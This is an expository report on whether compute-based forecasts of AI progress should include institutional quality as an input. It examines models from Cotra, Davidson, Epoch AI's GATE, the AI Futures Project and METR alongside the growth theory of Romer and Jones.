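# Should models of AI progress include the quality of institutions as an input?

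## What AI progress models are, and what economists mean by institutions

A model of AI progress uses assumptions about the resources going into artificial intelligence to estimate what AI systems will be able to do at a later date. Most such models rely on two quantities, the computing power developers can buy and how efficiently their software uses it. Economists who study why technology advances faster in some countries and periods than in others also consider the conditions in which research happens, such as whether inventors can keep what they earn, whether scientists can choose their own questions and move to good laboratories, and whether the state can get things built. They call most of these conditions institutions. The two literatures developed largely separately.

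### Compute and the software level

Compute, written C, is the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI models. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably used more than 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, and the gains in performance have followed regular curves, called scaling laws, across six orders of magnitude of model size.

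The same compute can still produce a better or worse model. Developers invent better algorithms (model designs and training procedures) and learn to filter and generate better training data. The software level, written S, is the amount of capability that a unit of compute yields with the best known algorithms, though in practice estimates of S also pick up better data. If a new method lets a developer reach last year's test score with a third of last year's compute, S has tripled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 and which beats GPT-4.5 on a range of tests.

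Effective compute is compute multiplied by the software level, C × S. If compute grows fivefold in a year and the software level grows threefold, developers can do what would have taken fifteen times as much compute as they had a year earlier, using the software of that time.

The growth of compute is fairly well recorded. *Trends in AI*, an Epoch AI dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The software level, S, is much harder to measure because nobody observes it directly. Researchers estimate the compute behind each released model and infer S from test scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that S grows two to six times a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay, guesses ten times, with an 80 per cent interval from two to fifty,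 and suspects that better data accounts for much of the growth.

A compute-based forecast projects these growth rates forward and infers capability from the result. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make the compute projection in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. In their projection, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, spending on chips grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms improve about 3 times. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade.

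The second half, from effective compute to what a system can do, needs a measure of capability. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used the "time horizon" of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human professional, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. They assumed that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require compute. On that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. When they used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows around 2028, AI systems reached month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and their check on the underlying relationship covered only two families of models. But it shows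 how much such a forecast depends on the path of compute.

### The rules of the game

Economists usually use "institutions" to mean the rules under which bodies such as universities and courts operate. In ordinary speech the word refers to the bodies themselves. In *Institutions* (1991), the economic historian Douglass North defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". Constitutions, laws and property rights are formal constraints, and customs and codes of conduct are informal ones. North's *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (1992) added enforcement to the definition and distinguished institutions, the rules of the game, from organisations, the players. Most later writers follow this distinction. Patent law is an institution in this sense, as is the expectation among scientists that they will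 publish what they find, while OpenAI and Stanford University are organisations.

Rules affect technology because they affect what is worth learning. In North's example, organisations learn to be better pirates if piracy pays best, and learn to raise productivity if that pays best. Rules also affect how far ahead people are willing to invest. North argued that a capital market will not develop where a ruler can seize assets at will, and England's took shape after 1688, when Parliament gained supremacy over the Crown. AI also depends on long-term investment. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three to five years for a chip factory. Investors in either are betting that the rules on property, tax and electricity will still hold when it opens.

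Institutional quality is how well a country's rules protect and enable productive activity. Economists usually score it with an index, and the choice of index matters a lot.

Institutions affect frontier research through property rights, research freedom, migration and state capacity. Property rights determine who may own an invention, a dataset or a trade secret, and therefore who gains by paying for one. Research freedom is how free scientists are to choose their questions and to see and publish results. Migration lets researchers work alongside particular colleagues and machines, subject to laws on who may do so. State capacity is a government's ability to raise money, build, regulate and enforce its decisions.

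Unlike the other concepts, state capacity describes a government more than a rule. Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama's *States and economic growth* (2017) defines it as the ability to collect taxes, enforce law and order, and provide public goods. A sceptic on the economics site Econlib quoted that definition and made up a parallel concept, "social capacity", to show that naming something that varies between countries doesn't explain why it varies. The objection is fair when the only sign of a capable state is that things got built, because capacity then can't explain why they got built. A forecaster can avoid this problem by measuring capacity separately from the outcome, for instance by the months it takes to get a power connection or the share of national income that a government collects in tax.

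### Slow institutions and fast policies

By North's definition, a visa fee and the independence of the courts are both institutions, but they are very different for a forecaster. In *Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions*, the economist Gérard Roland (2004) sorted rules by how quickly they can change. Social norms change slowly and continuously, because nobody can alter them by decree. Political institutions can change almost overnight. Legal systems fall in between, because a legislature can rewrite a law in a day, but whether people obey and enforce it depends on expectations that take far longer to change. It is convenient to call the rules that can be changed quickly by decree "policies" and the slower ones "institutions".

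| Channel | Slow institution | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Property rights | Courts that reliably uphold contracts and patents | A new exemption for training on copyrighted text |
| Research freedom | The norm that scientists publish their results | A freeze on grants in one field |
| Migration of researchers | Long-standing openness to foreign students | A visa fee |
| State capacity | A civil service able to plan and enforce | A licence requirement for chip exports |

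Most AI forecasts look five or ten years ahead. Over that span, the items in the left-hand column will usually change little, while those in the right-hand column can change several times. This difference in speed matters more because AI itself changes quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models doubles every 5.2 months, so a policy that lasts one year spans more than two doublings.

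The division is not strict. A government can impose a visa fee in weeks, but part of the effect comes years later, when students who went elsewhere would have finished their doctorates. Slow institutions can also change suddenly. Roland compares them to the pressure along a geological fault, which builds unnoticed until the ground moves, and argues that states which concentrate power in few hands tend to change rarely and abruptly. A long period without change under such a government is therefore weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

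### Creating technology and adopting it

The frontier is the most capable technology in existence at a given time. Diffusion is the spread of existing technology to people, firms and countries that did not create it. Institutions affect diffusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and training doctors. Software developers adopted coding assistants within one to four years.

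Much of the economics of institutions is about the diffusion of technology, or about national income, which depends heavily on diffusion. Roland's opening questions are typical: why Argentina fell from among the richest countries of the early twentieth century, why the Asian tigers took off, and why Britain industrialised before Spain. A country can grow quickly for decades by adopting machines that others invented, so a finding that good courts raise income does not show that they advance the technological frontier. The frontier can also advance through research in just one place. If research conditions worsen in one country and improve in another, the world average may stay the same while the leading laboratories speed up or slow down.

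The measurement of S also blurs the distinction. Developers can reach a given capability with less compute through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The Epoch AI essay describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Because the teacher had to exist first, these figures overstate the gain in software. Distillation spreads capability quickly but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, cannot directly advance the state of the art.

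This report is about how soon AI systems of a given capability are first created, wherever that happens. Adoption matters here only where it affects that timing. It does so mainly through revenue, since companies that earn too little from their current models may stop paying for larger ones.

### Leaving a factor out, holding it constant, letting it vary

A modeller who suspects that something matters can leave it out, hold it constant or let it vary. Whitfill and colleagues do all three. They leave researchers out of their main model, so compute alone drives the search for better algorithms. They hold constant how strongly the time horizon responds to compute, at the value that fits the years 2018 to 2025. They let compute vary along the path that OpenAI projected. Compute is therefore an exogenous input, meaning that the modeller supplies it and the model does not explain it. In an appendix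 they put researchers back in, and the result stays the same provided that research labour grows at about the same rate as compute.

More generally, a model can safely omit a factor as long as it stays constant or changes in step with something already in the model. For example, researchers infer S from AI models that companies have already released, so a measured rate of three times a year includes the effect of the patent law, visa rules and publishing habits those companies worked under. Extrapolating that rate assumes that those conditions will continue.

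Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rules then get worse and S doubles each year instead of tripling, while compute still grows fivefold a year. After five years, the software level is 32 times its starting value instead of 243 times, so effective compute is about 7.6 times lower than forecast. Developers reach the forecast level ten or eleven months late. A modeller who had included the rules as a constant could change it and rerun the calculation, while one who had left them out might attribute the whole miss to bad luck.

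For a long time, economists left institutions out of their analysis. North complained that few of them understood what efficient markets require of institutions, and that "they simply take institutions for granted". Besley and Persson similarly argue in *Origins of State Capacity* that the standard theory of markets implicitly assumes a government that enforces every contract perfectly. AI forecasters sometimes say openly that they leave institutions out. Genewein and colleagues state in a footnote that legal and regulatory constraints are beyond the scope of their report. They list a deliberate slowdown, through regulation or public backlash, as one of seven possible bottlenecks, but do not quantify it.

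A modeller who lets a factor vary must also decide where in the model to put it. An export rule on chips, for example, may affect S as well as C. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design. According to the Epoch AI essay, the Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times more efficient at thirty times that scale. If the gains from much of software progress grow with scale in this way, limits on compute, including regulatory ones, also slow the growth of S, and a modeller who lowers C but leaves S on its old trend will understate the damage. The experiments were tiny by frontier standards, and the headline estimates extrapolate them across about five orders of magnitude, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

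People who forecast AI progress project compute and the software level forward, and they mostly leave institutions out or assume they will not change. Should a forecast of the AI frontier also include the quality of the institutions under which researchers, companies and governments work? If so, which number in the model should change, and by how much?

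## What compute-based forecasts take as inputs and what they hold constant

None of the main compute-based forecasts has a term for institutions, but all of them contain numbers that depend on institutions, such as how many researchers will work on AI in 2028 and how many chips they will have. A forecast's assumptions about law and government therefore depend on how the modeller chose those numbers and whose researchers and chips the numbers describe.

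### Biological anchors and Davidson's takeoff model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI system with human abilities. One of Cotra's "biological anchors" was the computing a brain does while a person grows up, which Cotra put at about 10^24 operations over thirty years. Cotra then projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much a developer would spend on a single training run. The median forecast for human-level AI was 2050. All of these projections were exogenous inputs. Cotra chose the spending curve, for example, and the model had no way to calculate how a change in the law would affect it.

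Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). Davidson split the work of improving chips and algorithms into many tasks and assumed that AI would take over more of them as effective compute grew, which would speed up further progress. Epoch AI coded the model and published it as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website where users can change the settings and see a summary of 10,000 simulated futures. Davidson's own settings gave human-level AI in 2040. With newer data the same model gives dates about a decade earlier, in the late 2020s or early 2030s, entirely because its ordinary inputs, compute and algorithms, improved faster than Davidson had expected.

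### GATE: a world economy with one decision-maker

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, goes further by modeling the whole world economy. A single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, divides each year's world output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research to maximize the value of consumption over time. The model therefore determines spending on compute, which Cotra had set as an input.

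The software level grows according to

S′/S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

Here S′ is the increase in S per year, and I is the world's annual spending on software research. The exponent φ makes further gains harder as S rises, and the exponent λ sets how much extra spending helps. Epoch AI's default for λ is 0.14, so doubling the spending raises the growth rate of S by only about 10 per cent. The constant θ is research productivity. Epoch AI calculates it from an assumed growth in S of 70 per cent a year at the start of 2025, so it already includes the effects of the laws in force then.

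In *GATE*, Epoch AI also makes it expensive to add compute quickly. With the default settings, expanding the world's stock of compute by a quarter in one year costs about twice the normal price of the hardware, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price. Epoch AI based one of those settings on 635 chip-factory projects between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. Some of that regional difference could well come from institutions, such as the permit process or how good a government is at supplying land and power, but *GATE* uses a single setting of two years for the whole world.

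Epoch AI's model includes regulation only if the user adds it. A user can cap the size of training runs or tax hardware and see how much later automation comes, but has to choose when the rule starts and how strict it is, because the model doesn't predict either. Epoch AI left rules that keep AI out of certain occupations, such as law, for a later version. Those rules would affect the frontier only through AI's revenue.

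The model's assumption about property rights is harder to spot, because the planner makes them unnecessary. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub wrote that, apart from research spillovers, the planner's choices match those of a market economy with complete enough markets, and that good enough markets for intellectual property could take care of the spillovers too. The model therefore behaves as if it had a nearly perfect legal system, although it doesn't include one. Epoch AI built an optional correction that makes the planner underestimate the returns to research, as a firm does when rivals copy its discoveries. Golub thought that taxes and subsidies on investment would also be easy to add and could change the timelines a lot.

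In the default results, the planner behaves unlike any real government or company. It immediately puts 20 per cent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development, while the model's starting figure for actual spending on compute is $200 billion. Epoch AI called this unrealistic and advised readers to treat the results as qualitative. Institutions are one possible explanation of the gap, but Epoch AI attributed it to a technical assumption that AI can replace people at any task without extra equipment such as robots.

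### The AI Futures Model: one leading company

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. It covers only the leading AI company, and its main inputs are that company's researchers and compute, which the forecasters project outside the model. From these, it calculates how much of the company's research AI can do and how much faster the research goes as a result. A central milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so good that the company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

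The model has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by Thomas Kwa. One of them governs whether each doubling of METR's time horizon comes more easily than the last, and Kwa found that changing it could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This is probably the best practical excuse for ignoring institutions. If one technical guess can shift the forecast by 21 years, the effect of visa law will be too small to detect.

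The excuse gets weaker as technical uncertainty narrows, and forecasters tried to narrow it during 2026. In April the AI Futures Project reported that the median date of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the model, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to set the date that do not rely on the time horizon. One uses the leading company's revenue and the other uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The three forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), so people who share a model still differed by more than two years.

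The forecasters also admit in the August post that they had never been clear about whether they were predicting what would happen or what could happen. Their supplementary material implied that they had allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they had not thought much about it, and some of them had assumed the opposite. They decided that from then on their dates would be conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, without slowdowns such as government intervention. They considered this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

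This choice is reasonable and honest, but it makes the forecast conditional on assumptions that may not hold. It also leaves ordinary institutional conditions implicit in the projections of researchers and compute. Those projections get little attention. Brendan Halstead noted in August that nobody had updated them since December, although Halstead now expected more investment in AI than before. The August version is more useful for policy because it explicitly simulates the leading model's training run, partly so that the forecasters can estimate the effect of rules that reduce compute.

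### METR's equation, term by term

Kwa's own model has eight parameters, and it is the easiest place to see what a compute-based forecast contains. The central equation is

S′ = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

S′ is again the yearly increase in the software level, L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each gets L/(1−f) of human labour. That is twice as much as before if AI does half the tasks, and a hundred times as much if it does 99 per cent.

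C is compute. The exponents α and ζ are elasticities, so a one per cent rise in human labour per task raises research output by α per cent, and a one per cent rise in compute raises it by ζ per cent. In the last term, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S shows that the growth rate of S equals research output divided by S^β. If β is 0.5, a developer whose software level has quadrupled gets half the growth from the same research output.

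A second equation sets f, which rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, increases. The parameter v determines how steep the curve is. Compute therefore has two roles in the model, because researchers use it for experiments and it also makes the AI systems better at research.

| Quantity | METR's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of research tasks automated, f, in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
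| Effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% automation (e^(1/v)) | 4.5 to 67 times more (1/v from 1.5 to 4.2) |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Researchers, L | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute, C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; yearly growth then slows from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa describes these values as educated guesses, taken from other forecasting models and from asking people in the field. Each simulation draws new values from the ranges. The median simulation reaches 99 per cent automation of AI research in 2032. High β and a shallow automation curve delay that date most. Kwa found that both would have to be near the unfavourable end of their ranges to push it past 2036. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before then, "unless AI progress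 hits a wall or is deliberately slowed".

### What the paths of L and C assume about law

The table gives ranges for the technical quantities but a single path each for researchers (L) and compute (C). Most institutions would act on L and C, so METR's simulations don't vary the inputs that a government can change.

The number of researchers grows eightfold on the assumed path between January 2026 and January 2029. People can only fill those jobs if universities train them, immigration authorities admit them and employment contracts let them move. In 2029 growth drops from 100 per cent a year to 10 per cent, and Kwa does not say how much of the drop comes from each cause. A reader who expects migration rules to tighten or loosen in 2027 has no obvious way to tell whether the path already accounts for that change.

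Over the same three years compute grows about 18-fold. That growth requires investors to expect that they can keep what their data centres earn, local authorities to approve sites and power lines, and chips to cross borders from the few places that make them. Kwa took the near-term rate from Epoch AI's estimates and chose the later path to resemble the one in the AI Futures Model. Both carry over the conditions of the years the data come from. The path after 2030 also includes a slowdown, but it doesn't separate the effects of physics, money and government.

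METR's ranges imply that α lies between about 0.1 and 0.35, and ζ between about 0.5 and 0.9. If a change in the law suddenly halved the number of researchers, research output would fall by roughly 6 to 22 per cent. If it halved compute, research output would fall by roughly 30 to 46 per cent. The best AI system would also have half the effective compute, which would lower f. On these numbers, a chip rule that removed a given share of compute would change the forecast much more than a visa rule that removed the same share of researchers.

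Kwa found that the division between labour and compute hardly affects the date. This is consistent with the calculation because Kwa's test keeps both paths fixed. Labour (through automation) and compute both grow very quickly in every simulation, so it makes little difference how much progress is attributed to each. It would make a great deal of difference if one of them stopped growing. When Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's slower spending path, the projected arrival of AI systems that complete month-long tasks was delayed by seven years at 80 per cent reliability and four years at 50 per cent.

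It also matters whose labor (L) and compute (C) a model counts. The leading company can double its researchers in a year by hiring them from competitors, which mainly requires contracts that let people leave. The world as a whole can't gain researchers this way. If a country makes its visas expensive, a company there can lose researchers while the global number stays almost unchanged. The effect on the frontier then depends on whether the leading company is in that country and whether those researchers are as productive elsewhere. A model of the world economy misses the company's loss of researchers, while a model of one company misses the possibility that another company takes the lead.

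| Model | Supplied from outside | Held constant | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Compute needed, its price, algorithmic progress, spending | The anchor to the human brain | The largest training run anyone can afford |
| Davidson (2023) | Compute needed, growth of investment | Returns to research | The world economy |
| *GATE* (2025) | Starting stocks, population growth, physical limits | θ, returns to research, cost of expanding quickly | The world economy under one planner |
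| AI Futures Model (2025–26) | The company's researchers and compute | Returns to research, no deliberate slowdown | The leading company |
| METR (2026) | L and C | α, ζ, β and v within each simulation | The best AI system, wherever it is |

### The forecast of November 2026

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published its most aggressive forecast yet. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used these estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

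All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. The 2027 date assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, they call on governments and companies to pause, or at least substantially slow, frontier development, which would break that assumption.

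The condition excludes only deliberate slowdowns. Queues for grid connections and visa backlogs for the people who would work with a data centre also delay it, so the forecasters' assumed inputs have to allow for both. Holding institutions constant makes little difference over a year or so, because slow institutions won't change much before the end of 2027, most of the chips that companies will use by then are on order or already running, and the obvious institutional threat to the forecast is a sudden policy, which the condition excludes. The assumption is much harder to defend for Lifland's August median of 2030, and harder still for the upper end of Lifland's range, which ran to 2070.

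Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepted that AI research was accelerating but disputed what follows. METR's findings concern the automation of AI research, and METR had no evidence on the step from there to expertise in every field. People who expect slower progress have long argued that this step depends on outside factors, such as collecting data in fields other than AI. If they are right, institutions become more important after AI research is automated, because a company with unlimited AI researchers would still need permission to run medical trials or see private records. Tadepalli also thought that more compute for experiments was a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. In METR's equation, that would make part of the speed-up an effect of C, which depends on what companies can buy and build.

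### The best evidence for leaving institutions out

Forecasters could defend themselves by showing that a model with only compute and labour explains the past. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, came closest to doing this. They used a standard equation from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research in a year, K is the stock of computing power, and L is the number of researchers. A is productivity, which includes everything K and L leave out. If institutions matter beyond their effect on K and L, they would be part of A.

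Douglas and Verstyuk built K from official US figures for investment in computers, divided by the price of computing power and reduced each year for depreciation. For L they counted computer systems analysts and computer scientists in the US. The study's most attractive feature is that the weights came from a separate source. In the US industry that provides scientific research and development services, employees received about 80 per cent of the value added in 2017. If firms pay workers and equipment what they contribute, labour's weight is 0.8 and compute's is 0.2. Douglas and Verstyuk then had to fit only the average level of A.

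If compute doubles every two years and is raised to the power 0.2, its contribution doubles every ten years, and AI papers and patents did double about every ten years. The fit is good for such a simple model. R², the share of the variation in a series that the model accounts for, was 0.93 for patents, 0.88 for papers, 0.79 for chess programs, 0.73 for an index that combines thousands of AI benchmarks, 0.71 for language modelling and 0.66 for image recognition.

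AI research has had periods of disappointment and reduced funding, known as "AI winters", usually dated to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. These were partly institutional events, since government agencies and companies decided to cut the field's funding. Douglas and Verstyuk report in a footnote that neither period looks like an outlier in their framework. If funding collapses of that size had no visible effect on A, forecasters have more reason to treat A as constant.

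The footnote is weak evidence, though. The series have one observation per decade before 2000 and one per year afterwards. The longest, for papers, has 26 observations, only four of them (1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000) from before 2001. The whole first winter falls between two of those four. Douglas and Verstyuk also acknowledge that several decades of annual data make a small sample. And K, L and the outputs all rise over time, so a fairly high R² would be likely even if the model left out something important.

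The weights also conflict with METR's. In Douglas and Verstyuk's equation, halving the number of researchers reduces output by 43 per cent and halving compute reduces it by 13 per cent, whereas in METR's equation compute matters most. The two aren't directly comparable, because papers and patents aren't the same as gains in software efficiency, and an industry that spends 80 per cent of its income on staff is a poor proxy for companies that buy chips by the hundred thousand. METR's weights are meant for those companies, but they are guesses. Until somebody measures the weights there, a forecaster can't be sure whether rules on migration or rules on chips would slow AI progress more.

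The equation fits recent years less well. The benchmark index doubled every two and a half to three years, and patents grew about as fast after 2012, both well above the predicted rate. Douglas and Verstyuk had assumed that AI's share of all computing was constant. That was a safe assumption for forty years, but they suspect the share then rose sharply within about a decade. Sales by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022.

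The study's geographical coverage is its most serious limit for the question of institutions. Capital, labour and the weights all come from US statistics, while the papers, patents and benchmark results come from researchers around the world. The study has no second country for comparison, and the US kept its courts, patent system and research universities throughout the period. We would expect a constant A in these data if institutions had no effect, but also if they had a large effect and changed little in the US.

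## Where institutions enter the theory of economic growth

Growth economists used a term like Douglas and Verstyuk's A long before anyone modelled AI. In the 1950s they attributed almost all growth in output per hour to technological change, but their standard model treated technology as free and as coming from outside the economy. Since 1990 they have explained technology as the product of paid work, and whether anyone pays for that work depends partly on institutional rules.

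### Why ideas need incentives

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, began with the nonrivalry of ideas, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a hard disk drive and builds a factory that makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and a second workforce, but not a second design.

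This makes designs cheap to share but hard to fund. If competition pushes the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, sales cover the wages and the factory but not the 10,000 hours of design work. Firms will pay for that work only if they can charge more than the cost of making one more drive for a while, so they need some way to stop rivals from copying the design. A good is excludable if its owner can do this. Romer pointed out that nonrivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on the legal system, which is how institutions enter the theory.

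In Romer's model the exclusion is only partial. An inventor with a patent can stop other people from making the product, but they can still read the patent and use what they learn to design something else. Each design therefore adds to a stock of knowledge that every researcher can use for free. Inventors earn nothing from that contribution, which is one reason why the market in the model puts too few skilled people into research. In the notation of this report, Romer's equation for new ideas is

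S′ = θ · L · S

where S is the stock of ideas, L is the number of skilled people doing research and θ is their productivity. Dividing by S shows that ideas grow at the rate θ · L. If better rules permanently drew more people into research, growth would be permanently faster. Romer admitted that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", because it followed from multiplying by S and not by some weaker function of S.

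### Ideas get harder to find

Romer's equation implies that growth should accelerate as the number of researchers rises. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of industrialised countries contradicts this. The number of American scientists and engineers in research rose more than fivefold after the early 1950s, but productivity growth did not rise. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, applied the same reasoning to policy. If lasting changes in policy had lasting effects on growth, US growth should show large, persistent shifts, unless those changes happened to cancel out. US growth shows no such shifts.

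Jones's remedy was to replace S with S^(1−β), where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021), each doubling took 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as in the early 1970s. That implies a β of about 0.2 for chips. Jones puts β at about 3 for the US economy as a whole.

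METR's forecasting equation is Jones's equation with compute as a second input and AI systems doing some of the work. It has no θ, and it can do without one as long as θ never changes, because a constant multiplier disappears into the units in which the modeller measures S. Institutions do change, so the multiplier has to go back in. Leaving AI's own contribution aside for the moment, the idea production function becomes

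S′ = θ · L^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

S is again the software level, and the other letters are as in METR's equation. θ is research productivity, which covers anything that changes how many discoveries the same people make with the same machines. If researchers stop reading each other's results, or spend a day a week on paperwork, θ falls while L and C stay the same.

### Level effects and growth effects

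Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of the software level:

S′/S = θ · L^α · C^ζ / S^β

Suppose that β is above zero and that the research input, L^α · C^ζ, grows at a steady rate. The growth rate of S can settle down only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The bottom, S^β, grows β times as fast as S. In the long run, therefore,

growth rate of S = (growth rate of L^α · C^ζ) / β

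θ has dropped out, because multiplying the top by a constant doesn't change how fast it grows. To see what θ does change, call this long-run growth rate g and solve for S:

S = (θ · L^α · C^ζ / g)^(1/β)

If θ doubles, S ends up 2^(1/β) times as high as it otherwise would have, which is twice as high if β is 1 and four times as high if β is 0.5. Growth speeds up for a time, but researchers use up the easier improvements sooner, and growth returns to its old rate with S on a higher path. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, derived the same level effect for income per person in a whole economy.

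If β is zero, S^β equals 1 and the growth rate of S is θ · L^α · C^ζ. Doubling θ then doubles the growth rate for as long as the improvement lasts, which is a growth effect.

A forecaster who overlooks a change in θ makes a very different mistake in the two cases. Suppose θ falls by 20 per cent and stays there. If β is above zero, the damage to the software level has a ceiling:

| β | Where the value comes from | Eventual loss in S from a lasting 20% fall in θ |
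|---|---|---|
| 3 | Jones, US economy | 7% |
| 1 | METR, top of its range | 20% |
| 0.3 | METR, bottom of its range | 52% |
| 0.2 | Jones, computer chips | 67% |
| 0 | Romer | No limit |

If β is zero and S would otherwise have tripled every year, S is a third of the forecast after five years and a ninth after ten, and the gap keeps widening. The effect of temporary policies also depends on β. If β is above zero, a two-year disruption does no permanent harm in the model, because the improvements that researchers missed are still there and are relatively easy to find when conditions recover, but if β is zero, S never returns to its old path.

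How quickly growth recovers depends on how fast the inputs grow. Jones gives a formula for the time growth takes to move halfway back to its long-run rate. For the whole economy, with β at 3, growth of 2 per cent takes 14 years to fall halfway back to 1 per cent. With the chip industry's β of 0.2, it takes about two centuries. Recovery is much faster in AI because its inputs are growing much faster. On METR's assumptions up to 2029, taking the middle of its ranges for α and ζ, the research input grows about 2.2-fold a year. If θ then fell by 20 per cent, the formula implies that software growth would recover half the lost speed in about a year. A fall in θ would do most of its harm within the first few years, the period that AI forecasts cover.

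Level effects can also look like growth effects for a long time. Jones calculates that more than 80 per cent of the growth in US income per person since the 1950s came from changes that can't go on for ever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research. One of these changes is institutional in North's sense: the decline of discrimination that had kept many women and Black Americans out of the jobs that suited them best. It added perhaps 0.3 percentage points to annual growth between 1960 and 2010. Jones stresses that this figure is uncertain, but it is about as large as the contribution of population growth, which in Jones's theory is the only source of growth in the very long run.

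### When a rule changes growth even if β is above zero

The derivation assumed that the growth rates of L and C stayed constant. A rule that slows the growth of either one lowers the long-run growth rate of S, whatever the value of β. With values from the middle of METR's ranges, if compute grew twofold a year instead of 2.6-fold, the long-run growth of the software level would drop from about 3.4-fold a year to 2.6-fold. Extra paperwork for each experiment lowers θ, which shifts the path of S down once without changing its long-run growth rate. A permit system that caps how much electricity a country can add each year slows the growth of C, and the shortfall keeps growing for as long as the cap binds.

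AI systems that do research complicate this, because a higher software level then produces more research labour. In METR's equation, the labour available per task rises with effective compute. Once AI does nearly all the tasks, this has the same effect as lowering β by α times v, where v is the speed of automation. In the middle of METR's ranges this makes little difference, and a 20 per cent fall in θ eventually lowers S by 32 per cent instead of 29. But at the most favourable values in those ranges, the effective β is only about 0.07, and the same fall in θ would eventually lower S by more than 95 per cent.

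*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) describes a stronger version of this loop, in which more ideas produce more output, which pays for more AI systems, which find more ideas. In Davidson's account, people played the role of the AI systems until about 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children instead of more. If AI restored the loop strongly enough to cancel β, institutions would have growth effects again, and even a small change in θ would change when growth accelerates.

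### The dispute over long-run growth

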